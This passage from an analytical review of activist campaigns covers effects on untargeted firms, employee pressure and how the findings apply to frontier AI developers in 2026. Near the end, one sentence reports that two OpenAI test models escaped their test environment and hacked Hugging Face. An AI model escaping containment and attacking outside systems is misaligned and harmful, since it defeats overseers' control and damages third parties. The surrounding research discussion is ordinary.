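McDonnell and colleagues counted every agreement equally, so a promise to add a page to a report counted as much as a promise to close a polluting plant. The withdrawn proposals are on file, so researchers could read them and check what came of each one three years later, though this would be slow.

None of this would settle whether committees cause receptivity or merely accompany it. To find out, researchers would need companies that set up a committee for reasons unrelated to their own attitude, for example because a new law required one at every company above a certain size. They could compare these companies with those just below the threshold. If only the companies above it became more receptive, the willingness of particular managers to listen could hardly explain the difference.

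## Effects on firms that were not targeted

Within hours of StarKist's dolphin-safe pledge, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea made similar promises. Researchers call a campaign's effects on untargeted companies spillovers. Activists care about spillovers because they seldom have the resources to campaign against a whole industry.

A campaign can affect companies it did not target in three ways. Managers may fear that their company will be next. They may learn from the campaign what the public will tolerate, even if they expect no trouble from activists. They may also copy the target's new practice because the target's decision makes it look workable or respectable.

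All three reasons could have applied to the tuna canners. Activists had already picketed the company behind Chicken of the Sea, StarKist's announcement suggested that shoppers would pay a little more, and a rival without the label might have lost sales. But the labelling bills before Congress could also have led each of the three canners to act independently.

### Fear of being next

Baron and Diermeier describe a domino effect in which rivals change for fear of becoming the next target. They add that activists may demand more from the second company than from the first, which gives rivals another reason to move early.

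In *Responding to public and private politics*, Reid and Toffel (2009) studied whether S&P 500 companies disclosed their climate strategies through the Carbon Disclosure Project, a questionnaire sent on behalf of investors. Companies were more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed a resolution against them, and also if shareholders had filed one against another company in their industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when they concerned a different industry.

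Firms that were not targeted may have disclosed because they feared being targeted next, but their managers may also have learned from a resolution at a rival that investors wanted the information. Disclosure takes little effort, and a company that answers a questionnaire may go on emitting as much as before.

Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the threat. In November 2021 the US stock-market regulator unexpectedly made it harder for companies to keep climate proposals off the ballot. This raised the chance of a proposal at every high-emitting company at once, before shareholders had used the new rule against any of them. These companies' shares had an abnormal return of −1.6% when the regulator announced the change, a loss of about $320m for a company worth $20bn. The companies then talked more with the people behind the proposals and with other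 stakeholders, but Matsusaka and colleagues found no evidence that they cut their emissions, promised to cut them or invested more.

Like the Seattle study's, the share-price result rests on a single event, so a change in energy prices on the same days could look like a reaction to the rule. The emissions result is more useful here because it suggests that fear of a shareholder proposal makes managers more willing to talk, but not necessarily to change what the company does. A boycott might frighten them more, since shareholder votes rarely bind the board.

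Companies that fear a campaign can also seek protection by working with a cooperative activist group. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, ran an online experiment in which participants played two internet companies and two activist groups, one cooperative and one confrontational. The cooperative group could work with only one company, and the confrontational group targeted the other. The more harm the confrontational group could do, the more the companies offered to work with the cooperative one.

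The rules of the game guaranteed that the rejected company would be attacked, but real managers can't know whether an attack will follow. Protection is also less reliable in practice. The office-supplies chain Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor a paper supplier accused of deforestation, but the Rainforest Action Network still protested at Staples stores.

### What protests against Walmart told Target

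A retailer can learn how a town might react to a new store from protests against another retailer's plans, and may then stay away or go ahead. *Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations* (Yue, Rao and Ingram, 2013) tested this on the two largest American discount chains. Between 1998 and 2008, Walmart proposed 2,049 stores and met protests over 805 of them, while Target proposed 1,110 and met protests over 74. Newspapers attributed the difference to Target's better image, but Target had also usually followed Walmart into an area. In 77% of the places where Target proposed a store, Walmart had proposed one within 15 miles during the previous three years.

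Yue and colleagues recorded whether Target proposed a store in each of about 25,000 cities, towns and villages across the country in each year from 2001 to 2008. Their main analysis covers 62,576 yearly observations of places near a recently proposed Walmart store. They took reports of protests from news databases and from Sprawl-Busters, a group that opposes big stores. Protests included rallies, petitions, lawsuits and demands for traffic studies.

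"Information Spillovers from Protests Against Corporations: A Tale of Walmart and Target" predicted that Target's response to protests against Walmart would depend on who was protesting and why. Unions oppose Walmart almost everywhere, so Target could learn little about a particular town from a union-led protest, but should learn more from one led by residents, merchants or local politicians. Target could also ignore complaints that applied only to Walmart, such as too many Walmarts nearby, but not an attempt to limit the size of all new stores.

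Target was less likely to propose a store where local people had led protests against Walmart, but union-led protests made no significant difference. Target also avoided places where campaigners had tried to cap the size of stores. General complaints about big stores, such as their effect on local shops, made no clear difference after controlling for the other kinds of protest.

Yue and colleagues report that each locally led protest lowered the chance of a Target store proposal by about 2.1 percentage points in places where Target had neither a store nor a recent proposal within 15 miles, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. These figures are hard to interpret because Target proposed a store in only about 1% of cases and the chance can't fall below zero. The table instead applies the study's coefficients to a place where Target had a 1% chance of proposing a store in a given year.

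| After one more protest against Walmart | Chance if Target knew the area | Chance if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Led by local people, with some complaints about big stores in general | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Led by local people, with complaints only about Walmart | 0.7% | 0.7% |

(The calculation is rough. It leaves out the small, uncertain effect of general complaints and a separate term for the share of Walmart's proposals that met protests, which would raise all four figures.)

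Local opposition to big stores in general seems to have kept Target out of unfamiliar places almost completely, while opposition only to Walmart had little effect.

Target could also learn from Walmart's reaction to protests. Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010), in *Trouble in Store*, argue that Walmart used store proposals as inexpensive tests, withdrawing when it met protests unless the store promised to be particularly profitable. A withdrawal was therefore a sign that Walmart had looked closely at the place and decided a store there wasn't worth the trouble. Where Target lacked local knowledge, it was much less likely to propose a store if Walmart had withdrawn a large share of its protested proposals. This result held in all six versions of the analysis, which used different distances and periods.

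The study has two weaknesses. It counts each protest for every place within 15 miles, so its tens of thousands of observations rest on at most 805 protests, and the margins of error are probably too narrow. The local protesters included merchants, who had their own reasons to keep out a competitor, so the protests may not have reflected what shoppers wanted.

### Copying a concession

Managers who watch a rival concede have to decide whether it changed because the new practice was sensible or because activists left it no choice. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford (2008) studied this in *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, using health benefits for employees' unmarried partners, including same-sex partners, which were controversial at the time. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose anti-communist record made his opening to China more convincing to conservatives than a liberal's would have been.

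Briscoe and Safford studied the spread of domestic partner benefits among Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2005. When companies known for resisting activists adopted the benefits, other companies became more likely to follow. Adoption by companies known for giving in to activists had much less influence.

An invented example shows why. A manager thinks the benefits are equally likely to be harmless or bad for business. A company that usually gives in would adopt them 90% of the time if they were harmless and 60% of the time if they were bad. For a company that usually resists, the rates would be 30% and 3%, respectively. If the first company adopts the benefits, the manager should think there is a 60% chance they are harmless. If the second company adopts them, the manager should think there is a 91% chance.

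Effects on untargeted companies complicate Baron and Diermeier's advice to target companies that are likely to give in. If a company has an 80% chance of conceding and one other company would follow it, a campaign would change 1.6 companies on average. A company with a 20% chance of conceding would need seven followers to match that. Activists who want to change a whole industry may sometimes do better with the harder target, but only if many companies would follow it.

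Timing is a problem for this explanation. Companies that resist activists tend to change late, when public opinion has moved and insurers have had time to work out what partner benefits cost. Other companies might have adopted them in those years anyway. From 1997 San Francisco also required companies with city contracts to offer equal benefits to employees' partners, which could have led both resistant and compliant companies to adopt them at around the same time.

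Whether untargeted organizations follow a concession may depend as much on how activists won it as on who made it. Briscoe, Abhinav Gupta and Mark Anner (2015), in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion*, studied American colleges that anti-sweatshop activists were urging to punish a supplier over its treatment of workers. Colleges that activists had not targeted were more likely to follow colleges that had acted after activists presented evidence than colleges that had acted after disruptive protests, such as sit-ins. When a college gives in to a sit-in, administrators elsewhere learn little about whether the supplier deserved to lose the contract.

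*For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe and Gupta, 2016) compares disruption to a bad cop and education to a good cop. *Protest Too Much?*, from the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, says disruption can be enough to make the targeted organisation change, and can draw attention that later makes other organisations listen to evidence.

Activists probably choose their tactics to suit each college, though. If they present evidence to administrators who seem open to it and occupy the offices of those who don't, the colleges that acted on evidence may have been more like the ones that followed their example. Colleges also don't compete on price the way clothing companies do, so a college risks less by acting first than a clothing company does.

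Disruption may still influence more firms than evidence does when those firms fear being targeted. In Baron and colleagues' experiment, companies offered more when the threatened harm was greater. Evidence seems to matter more when managers don't expect to be targeted and are unsure whether the practice is right.

### Rivals that gain

A campaign can also help a competitor. Modelo overtook Bud Light during the 2023 boycott, and other makers of electric and hybrid cars gained sales as buyers left Tesla. A competitor that gains from a campaign has less reason to change its own conduct and may even have reason to hope the campaign continues.

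Whether rivals gain or suffer probably depends on whether the complaint also applies to them. American shoppers avoided brands that merely sounded French in 2003, while nobody blamed Modelo for Bud Light's advertising. Target's case falls in between because it could distinguish itself from Walmart but also ran big stores. Yue and colleagues found that, with other kinds of protest held constant, complaints aimed only at Walmart made Target more likely to propose a store. But local people also led most of those protests, which made Target less likely to propose one, and the two effects largely cancel out. The study measured Target's plans, not its customers' behavior, so it doesn't show that shoppers switched.

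Walmart did not benefit in a similar way from protests against Target. It avoided places where those protests had happened, even when the complaints concerned only Target. It may have reasoned that a town that rejected Target was unlikely to welcome Walmart.

A company that concedes to activists has a reason to press its rivals to do the same, because it now has costs that they don't. After Citigroup conceded to the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to change too, and RAN accepted. Citigroup also set up the Equator Principles with three other banks. Baron and colleagues count 80 banks in 34 countries that had signed up a decade later, but this doesn't show how much each bank changed its lending.

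*Radical Repertoires* tracks 300 large companies between 1993 and 2007 and finds that some joined activist groups in sponsoring boycotts of other companies' practices. Most of these were companies that activists had targeted repeatedly and that were losing ground to them. Activists challenged them significantly less often afterwards. The sponsorship may have won the activists over, but the companies may also have started sponsoring boycotts during an unusually bad period that would have ended anyway.

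### Spillover or a shared cause

Companies in the same industry face the same laws, scandals, customers and news. If several change after activists target one of them, a shared cause may explain both the changes and the campaign.

In a hypothetical example, shareholders file climate resolutions at a few companies in one industry and at none in another. Meanwhile, several states are considering bills on emissions reporting. A researcher measures how much climate disclosure rises among companies that received no resolution.

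| | Companies in states with the bill | Rise in those states | Rise in other states | Rise overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry with resolutions | 80% | 22 points | 7 points | 19 points |
| Industry without resolutions | 20% | 17 points | 2 points | 5 points |

Overall, disclosure rose by 14 points more in the industry with resolutions. But the difference was five points both among companies that faced the bill and among those that didn't. The other nine points come from the bill, which affected a larger share of that industry. Reid and Toffel address this problem by considering regulatory threats as well as resolutions.

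But researchers can only adjust for causes they have measured, and activists don't choose industries at random. In *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change*, Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues (2024) examined 944 climate proposals at 343 US companies between 2009 and 2022 and found that activists targeted larger and more carbon-intensive companies. Untargeted companies in the same industries are also likely to emit a lot, so investors and regulators would have been asking them about the climate even if activists had not targeted their rivals.

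A scandal is harder to control for than a law, which has a date and a list of companies that it covers. A factory disaster, for example, may provoke a campaign and also worry every clothing company to some degree.

One remedy is to compare each company only with others in the same industry and year, which removes anything that affected them all equally, including spillover from the campaign. To detect any remaining spillover, the researcher needs a reason to expect that the campaign affected some companies more than others, for example because they share a town, a supplier or a director with the target.

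Because the protests were local, Yue and colleagues could compare Target's behaviour across places that had different protests but the same Target managers and the same national news. They estimated Walmart's proposals, the protests, Walmart's withdrawals and Target's proposals together, allowing unmeasured features of a place to influence all four. In places where Walmart withdrew more often than the model predicted, Target was also more likely to propose a store than predicted. An analysis that ignored this would have understated how much Walmart's withdrawals deterred Target. The method still relies on assumptions about how the unmeasured features are distributed. The model includes one variable that should affect Walmart's plans and not Target's, the distance to Walmart's nearest distribution centre, but it has no comparable variable for the protests.

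Researchers can also check the timing. If the other companies began to change before the campaign started, the campaign can't have caused the change. Another check is to compare different kinds of protest. A new zoning law should deter Target no matter who marched against Walmart, so if Target's response depends on the kind of protest, the law alone can't explain it. Rule changes like the one in 2021 are useful because the regulator, not the activists, chose the date, though studies of them measure the effect of a threat rather than of a particular campaign.

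Spillovers also complicate studies that compare targeted companies with similar untargeted ones. In McDonnell and Werner's study, politicians refunded more money to boycotted companies than to their matches in the same industry. If politicians shifted their support from a boycotted company to its rival, the comparison would overstate the harm by including the rival's gain. If the boycott made them wary of the whole industry, the comparison would understate the harm.

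## Employees and recruits as a source of pressure

An activist campaign can drive a company's employees to its rivals, as well as its customers. Baron and Diermeier include turning students against an employer among the harms an activist can threaten. Worker representatives at Shell Germany were among the early objectors to the plan to sink the Brent Spar. A company that depends on people who are hard to replace may give in to a campaign even if it loses no sales.

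Employees' threat to leave is greatest when their skills are scarce, because each vacancy takes longer to fill. It is also more credible when a nearby competitor offers similar work at similar pay, because employees lose little by leaving. People who took a job partly for the company's mission have a further reason to leave if they decide the company has abandoned it.

Replacing skilled people is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *Corporate Social Impact Initiatives Make Employees More Loyal* cites reports that put the cost of replacing a management consultant at over 200% of annual salary. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers on $500,000 each and normally loses 100 a year. At 200% of salary, a campaign that raised departures to 130 would cost it about $30m a year, not counting any product delays. Losing 30 extra cashiers would have little effect on a supermarket chain.

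### What applicants give up for a responsible employer

Researchers have mostly studied the reverse question of whether good works attract applicants. *Corporate social performance and organizational attractiveness to prospective employees* (Turban and Greening, 1997) compared independent ratings of companies' social performance with their reputations and their attractiveness as employers. Companies with better ratings tended to have better reputations and to be more attractive as employers, but the relationships were modest. The correlations between reputation and the separate ratings, such as those for the environment and for product quality, were around 0.2, so each rating accounted for only about 4% of the variation in reputation.

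*Good Deeds and Misdeeds* finds that applicants prefer companies they have heard of, and that social performance matters only because it makes a company more familiar. Misdeeds may also make a company more familiar, so a campaign against an obscure company might even help it recruit. But familiarity can't easily explain a later experiment in which Greening and Turban varied companies' social records and found that people were less likely to pursue jobs at companies with poor records.

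People can say they would pursue a job without committing to anything, so later researchers studied real choices about pay. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers, 434 in the final sample, marked every payment from nothing to 30 cents that they would accept for a one-minute task. The computer then drew a payment at random, and only those who had marked it could do the task. Since their answers couldn't influence the draw, workers gained nothing by overstating the pay they required.

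Workers who had first read about the company's charitable giving would accept 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents for those who had not, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than others, and reading the message reduced that premium by about 6 cents. This comparison rests on few people, since probably only two or three dozen of the workers who saw no message had a perfect rating.

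Burbano then worked with a real start-up that was hiring for two data-entry jobs on Elance, a freelance marketplace. Of 79 applicants, those who had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131. This 44% gap is due in large part to a few very high bids. When Burbano analysed the logarithm of the bids, which reduces the influence of extreme values, the coefficient was −0.33. Burbano interprets this as a 33% reduction, but it corresponds to about 28%, and it too is significant only at the 10% level. The message also promised excellent customer service, which may have been part of what applicants responded to.

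For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List started a data-entry firm and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They answered 1,103 enquiries with an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the emails also included four sentences explaining that some of the firm's clients were charities, which it charged only its costs. The table shows the share of each group that applied.

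| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Email mentioning the charities | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences about the charities raised applications by 8.4 percentage points, or about 24%. The extra $4 an hour raised them by 11 points, or about 32%, so mentioning the charities had roughly the same effect as a $3 raise. The paper gives a margin of error of 8.0 to 8.7 points for the first estimate, which is far too narrow for a sample of this size. A rough calculation gives a range of about 3.5 to 13 points.

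The firm hired 170 of the applicants, and those recruited with the charity message worked about 15% faster. This fits Burbano's result for the best-rated workers. If a reputation for doing good attracts the most capable applicants, a company that loses that reputation may lose those applicants first.

Corporate social responsibility can also make employees behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked when the employer introduced it. They attribute this to workers feeling entitled to misbehave elsewhere after taking part in something good.

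### Who stays

The best evidence on retention comes from a large management consultancy that lets its staff spend a few months on projects for charities and development agencies. Participants take a pay cut of up to 50% and give up business-class travel and luxury hotels, yet the projects have a waiting list. *Corporate Social Initiatives and Employee Retention*, by Christiane Bode, Jasjit Singh and Michelle Rogan, uses the firm's individual employee records. Across 10,634 employees, participants were up to 32% less likely to leave than comparable colleagues, INSEAD Knowledge reports. If 20 in 100 consultants normally left in a given period, as few as about 14 in 100 participants would leave.

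Volunteers may have been more loyal to begin with. A survey of staff who had not yet taken part partly addresses this concern, since those keenest on the projects were, if anything, slightly more likely to be thinking of leaving. But a consultant who is already interviewing elsewhere probably won't sign up for a months-long project, even if she was once keen, and the firm may also have favoured people it wanted to keep. The benefit was smaller after projects of six months or more, and it disappeared for people sent to distant emerging markets, who found it hard to fit back in.

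### From good works to campaigns

None of these studies examined an activist campaign. They varied or measured a company's good works, while a campaign usually spreads bad news about a company people already know. Bad news might have a larger effect, since people often react more strongly to losses than to gains. The effect might also be smaller, because the temporary workers in these experiments knew almost nothing else about the employer, while an engineer with friends at a company has better sources of information than the campaign.

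Why workers care about a company's social record also affects which campaigns would hurt recruitment. In Burbano's survey, workers who saw the company's charitable giving as a sign that it treated its staff well would accept lower pay, while those who said the giving made them feel good would not accept significantly less. These are only correlations, but if applicants use a company's social record mainly to guess how it will treat them, an accusation about its own workplaces should put off more of them than one about harm to dolphins.

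When a company attracts employees through its mission, what it does is part of what it offers them. Frontier AI developers recruit this way and compete for a small number of experienced researchers. Most have their main offices in California, which doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. They also employ people who have protested before.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department use AI to identify objects in drone footage through a programme called Project Maven. Most of Google's staff learned of the work only in early 2018. That April, several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began by stating their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people resigned.

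On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

This was a clear concession, made within about two months. The contract was small, reportedly worth $15m at first, although leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250m a year. Google earned nearly all of its money from advertising, so the concession cost was low. The disruption cost was potentially high, because the signers included AI specialists whom every large technology company was trying to hire.

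The Pentagon continued with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. Google later reversed its position. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed from its principles the pledge not to build weapons. No staff protest on the scale of 2018 stopped the reversal. Technology companies had been laying people off since late 2022, which may have made staff more cautious, and several of Google's competitors were by then selling AI to the armed forces.

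A protest inside one company is weak if another will take the contract. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a joint letter that addressed this problem. Staff at the two companies signed it after Anthropic rejected a Defense Department arrangement that both of their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up. The signers argued that officials were playing the companies against one another, and that this works only while staff don't know where their counterparts stand.

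### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 a much larger group signed a statement about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

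A letter from AI insiders asking Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the programmer Simon Willison later noted 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

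OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' call for a slowdown. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the call's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

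The letter is therefore hard to count as pressure on employers. It names no company and makes no demand of one, so it isn't a campaign in the sense used here. The signers want government action, which is public politics. That action would also suit a company that is willing to slow down but afraid to do so alone, much as Citigroup wanted its rivals to adopt the lending standards it had accepted.

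The number of signatures is also weaker evidence of staff power than it looks, because signing a letter that the chief executive has signed carries little risk. But in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter that criticised their employers, and six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. The letter came soon after OpenAI dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

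The wording of the 2026 open letter attracted signers who disagreed with one another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits this to using "pacing" instead of "pause", separating preparing to act from acting, and not spelling out the worst dangers. The Decoder quotes signers with serious doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

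John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. Something like this followed in September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the release of more powerful tools, and that other company leaders joined his call. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman pledged to match this.

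The letter may have made these statements easier by showing each leader that people at the other companies agreed. But Amodei had signed it himself, so he was hardly giving in to his staff. The week before the letter, OpenAI also disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That gave the whole industry a reason to discuss slowing down, whatever its employees thought.

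### Who moves between AI developers

Staff can also put pressure on an employer by leaving to join or found a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI team that was later dissolved, resigned and publicly accused the company of putting products before safety. He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

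SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. These figures fit the idea that people who care about safety prefer the company best known for it, but they don't show why anyone moved. Anthropic was also growing fast, so it had many jobs to offer and its shares were likely to rise. If the ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, they also partly reflect company size, since a company with four times as many engineers would send four times as many to the other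 even if nobody had a preference.

Money explains some moves. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited several leading OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who became its chief scientist for AI and later signed the 2026 letter. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m. Whether or not the figure is accurate, it suggests how much companies value these researchers, and so how much they would lose if the researchers left over a matter of principle.

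Employees showed how strong a threat to quit can be in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. The threat worked because nearly all the staff made it and a rich company had offered to hire them. But they were seeking Altman's return rather than a safer company, and they also stood to lose a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86bn.

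### Why concerned staff stay

That episode supports the main objection to expecting much pressure from AI workers. They own shares or rights to future shares, so a concession that slowed their company's best product would make them poorer, as it would any other shareholder.

Departing OpenAI staff also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company, the news site Vox reported in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Few people would make the same choice, and those who signed could not explain publicly why they had left. After the report Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms.

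Unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay, discourage people from leaving the industry more than from changing employers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer would forfeit $6m in unvested shares by resigning. A competitor may offer her $5m in its own shares, so moving there would cost her $1m, while leaving for a university would cost her the full $6m. She can therefore afford to move to another AI developer, but not to stop working on frontier AI. This gives companies a reason to compete for staff concerned about safety by appearing safer than their rivals, but that is a much weaker pressure than staff refusing to build the systems.

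The belief that one's own employer is the safest has a similar effect. An engineer who thinks powerful AI will arrive anyway, and that a less careful company would otherwise build it first, has a moral reason to stay and work hard. She may also expect someone less worried to replace her if she leaves. The argument can be sound, but it is also convenient for employees whose shares are rising in value, and people at competing companies can't all be right that theirs is the safest.

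If concerned staff do move, they tend to join the company that already shares their concerns. Hirschman warned that such departures can weaken protest from within, because the members who care most are often the first to leave and those who stay complain less. Leike's departure may have embarrassed OpenAI, but it also removed one of the senior people most likely to object internally.

Employees who stay can still object. Nearly everyone who signed the Maven letter kept their job and their shares, and they won with only about a dozen resignations among them. Believing in the company may even make employees more willing to object when it breaks a promise, since they joined because of that promise. But the Maven signers asked Google to give up a small contract that most of them didn't work on. Staff who asked an AI developer to delay its next model would be asking it to give up far more, and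 they would bear much of the loss themselves.

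## Which findings should apply to frontier AI developers

Most of the companies in these studies were long established and publicly traded, and they sold familiar products whose sales changed slowly. Frontier AI developers fit that description to varying degrees, and their circumstances changed a great deal during 2026.

### Who owns the developers

Of the five companies, only OpenAI is still private. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI earlier in the year, as Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) notes. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have both been public for over a decade. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had moved its share offering to the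 first half of 2027.

| Developer | Ownership in December 2026 | Main source of money | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | Businesses that pay for its models | Annualised revenue up 70% in the third quarter |
| Anthropic | Listed since November | Almost entirely its AI models | $33.2bn in nine months, against $2.5bn a year earlier |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, listed | Advertising | Much slower, from a far larger base |
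| Meta | Listed | Advertising | Much slower, from a far larger base |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | Renting computers to other developers | SpaceX's AI revenue up more than ninefold in a year |

The growth figures for OpenAI come from Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*; those for Anthropic come from Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*; and those for SpaceX come from Sriram (2026), *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

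Outside shareholders have little say at any of the four listed companies. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by a company of its seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. A founder with that much power can ignore a fall in the share price, but can also accept a cost that other shareholders would refuse. The bargaining models therefore work better for companies that simply pursue profit.

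Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so supporters of a campaign could easily have bought shares. Shareholders normally have to hold their shares for at least a year before they can submit a proposal, so these buyers could submit their first ones in late 2027. These buyers can't win a vote against the founders, but managers sometimes agree to proposals anyway.

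### Growth that can hide a boycott

King's data didn't clearly confirm that falling sales help a boycott succeed, but a manager who is already losing customers has reason to fear losing more. Anthropic's managers lack that reason, because the company's revenue multiplied by 13 in a year.

Fast revenue growth can also hide the damage from a boycott. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If a boycott had cut its third-quarter sales by 28%, the same percentage Bud Light lost, revenue would still have been about 4% higher than in the second quarter.

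Managers could compare sales with their forecasts, but forecasts for a company like this have wide ranges, and the slowdown has other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to customers finding Anthropic's models weaker than its competitors' at the time. A boycott's organisers would struggle to show that they had caused any of it.

This protection lasts only as long as the growth does. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors not to expect comparable growth rates in future. Since late 2025 the company has also committed to paying at least $417bn for chips and servers, regardless of demand. A company with bills that large would be much more vulnerable to a boycott if its sales stopped growing.

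### Share prices that can't show a 1% loss

King and Soule found that a protest lowers a company's share price less when the company has already had heavy media coverage. This should hold for frontier AI developers, because investors learn little from a protest against a company they read about every day.

Anthropic's prospectus already contains the protesters' main accusation. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the prospectus has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, and that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Protesters who repeat the accusation therefore give shareholders no new information.

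In King's studies, companies conceded more often when the media covered the campaign itself, and targeting a famous company may not help a campaign get that coverage. News outlets can cover OpenAI every day without mentioning a protest there, because the protest competes for space with the company's product launches, lawsuits and fundraising.

Even if investors did react, it would be hard to tell. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and that they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 13% below the opening price. At the closing price the company was worth about $1.75tn, so a 1% fall would have cut its value by more than $17bn and still been hard to notice beside a 13% move.

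The reaction of SpaceX's shares to its 20 October results is almost as unhelpful. Sriram reported a rise of 2.5% that evening, Financial Express 7.3%, and The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* more than 8%. The reporters probably checked the price at different times.

By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 31 separate campaigns to have an even chance of detecting an average fall of 1% in a developer's share price, and about 145 to detect the 0.46% fall that King found. This assumes that the share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 2 percentage points, or about 2.8 points over two days. There are only four listed companies, and their shares often move together.

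An event study like King and Soule's also needs about a year of earlier stock prices, which Anthropic won't have until about early December 2027. Alphabet and Meta already have them, but AI models are only part of their business, so a campaign about the models should move their stock prices less.

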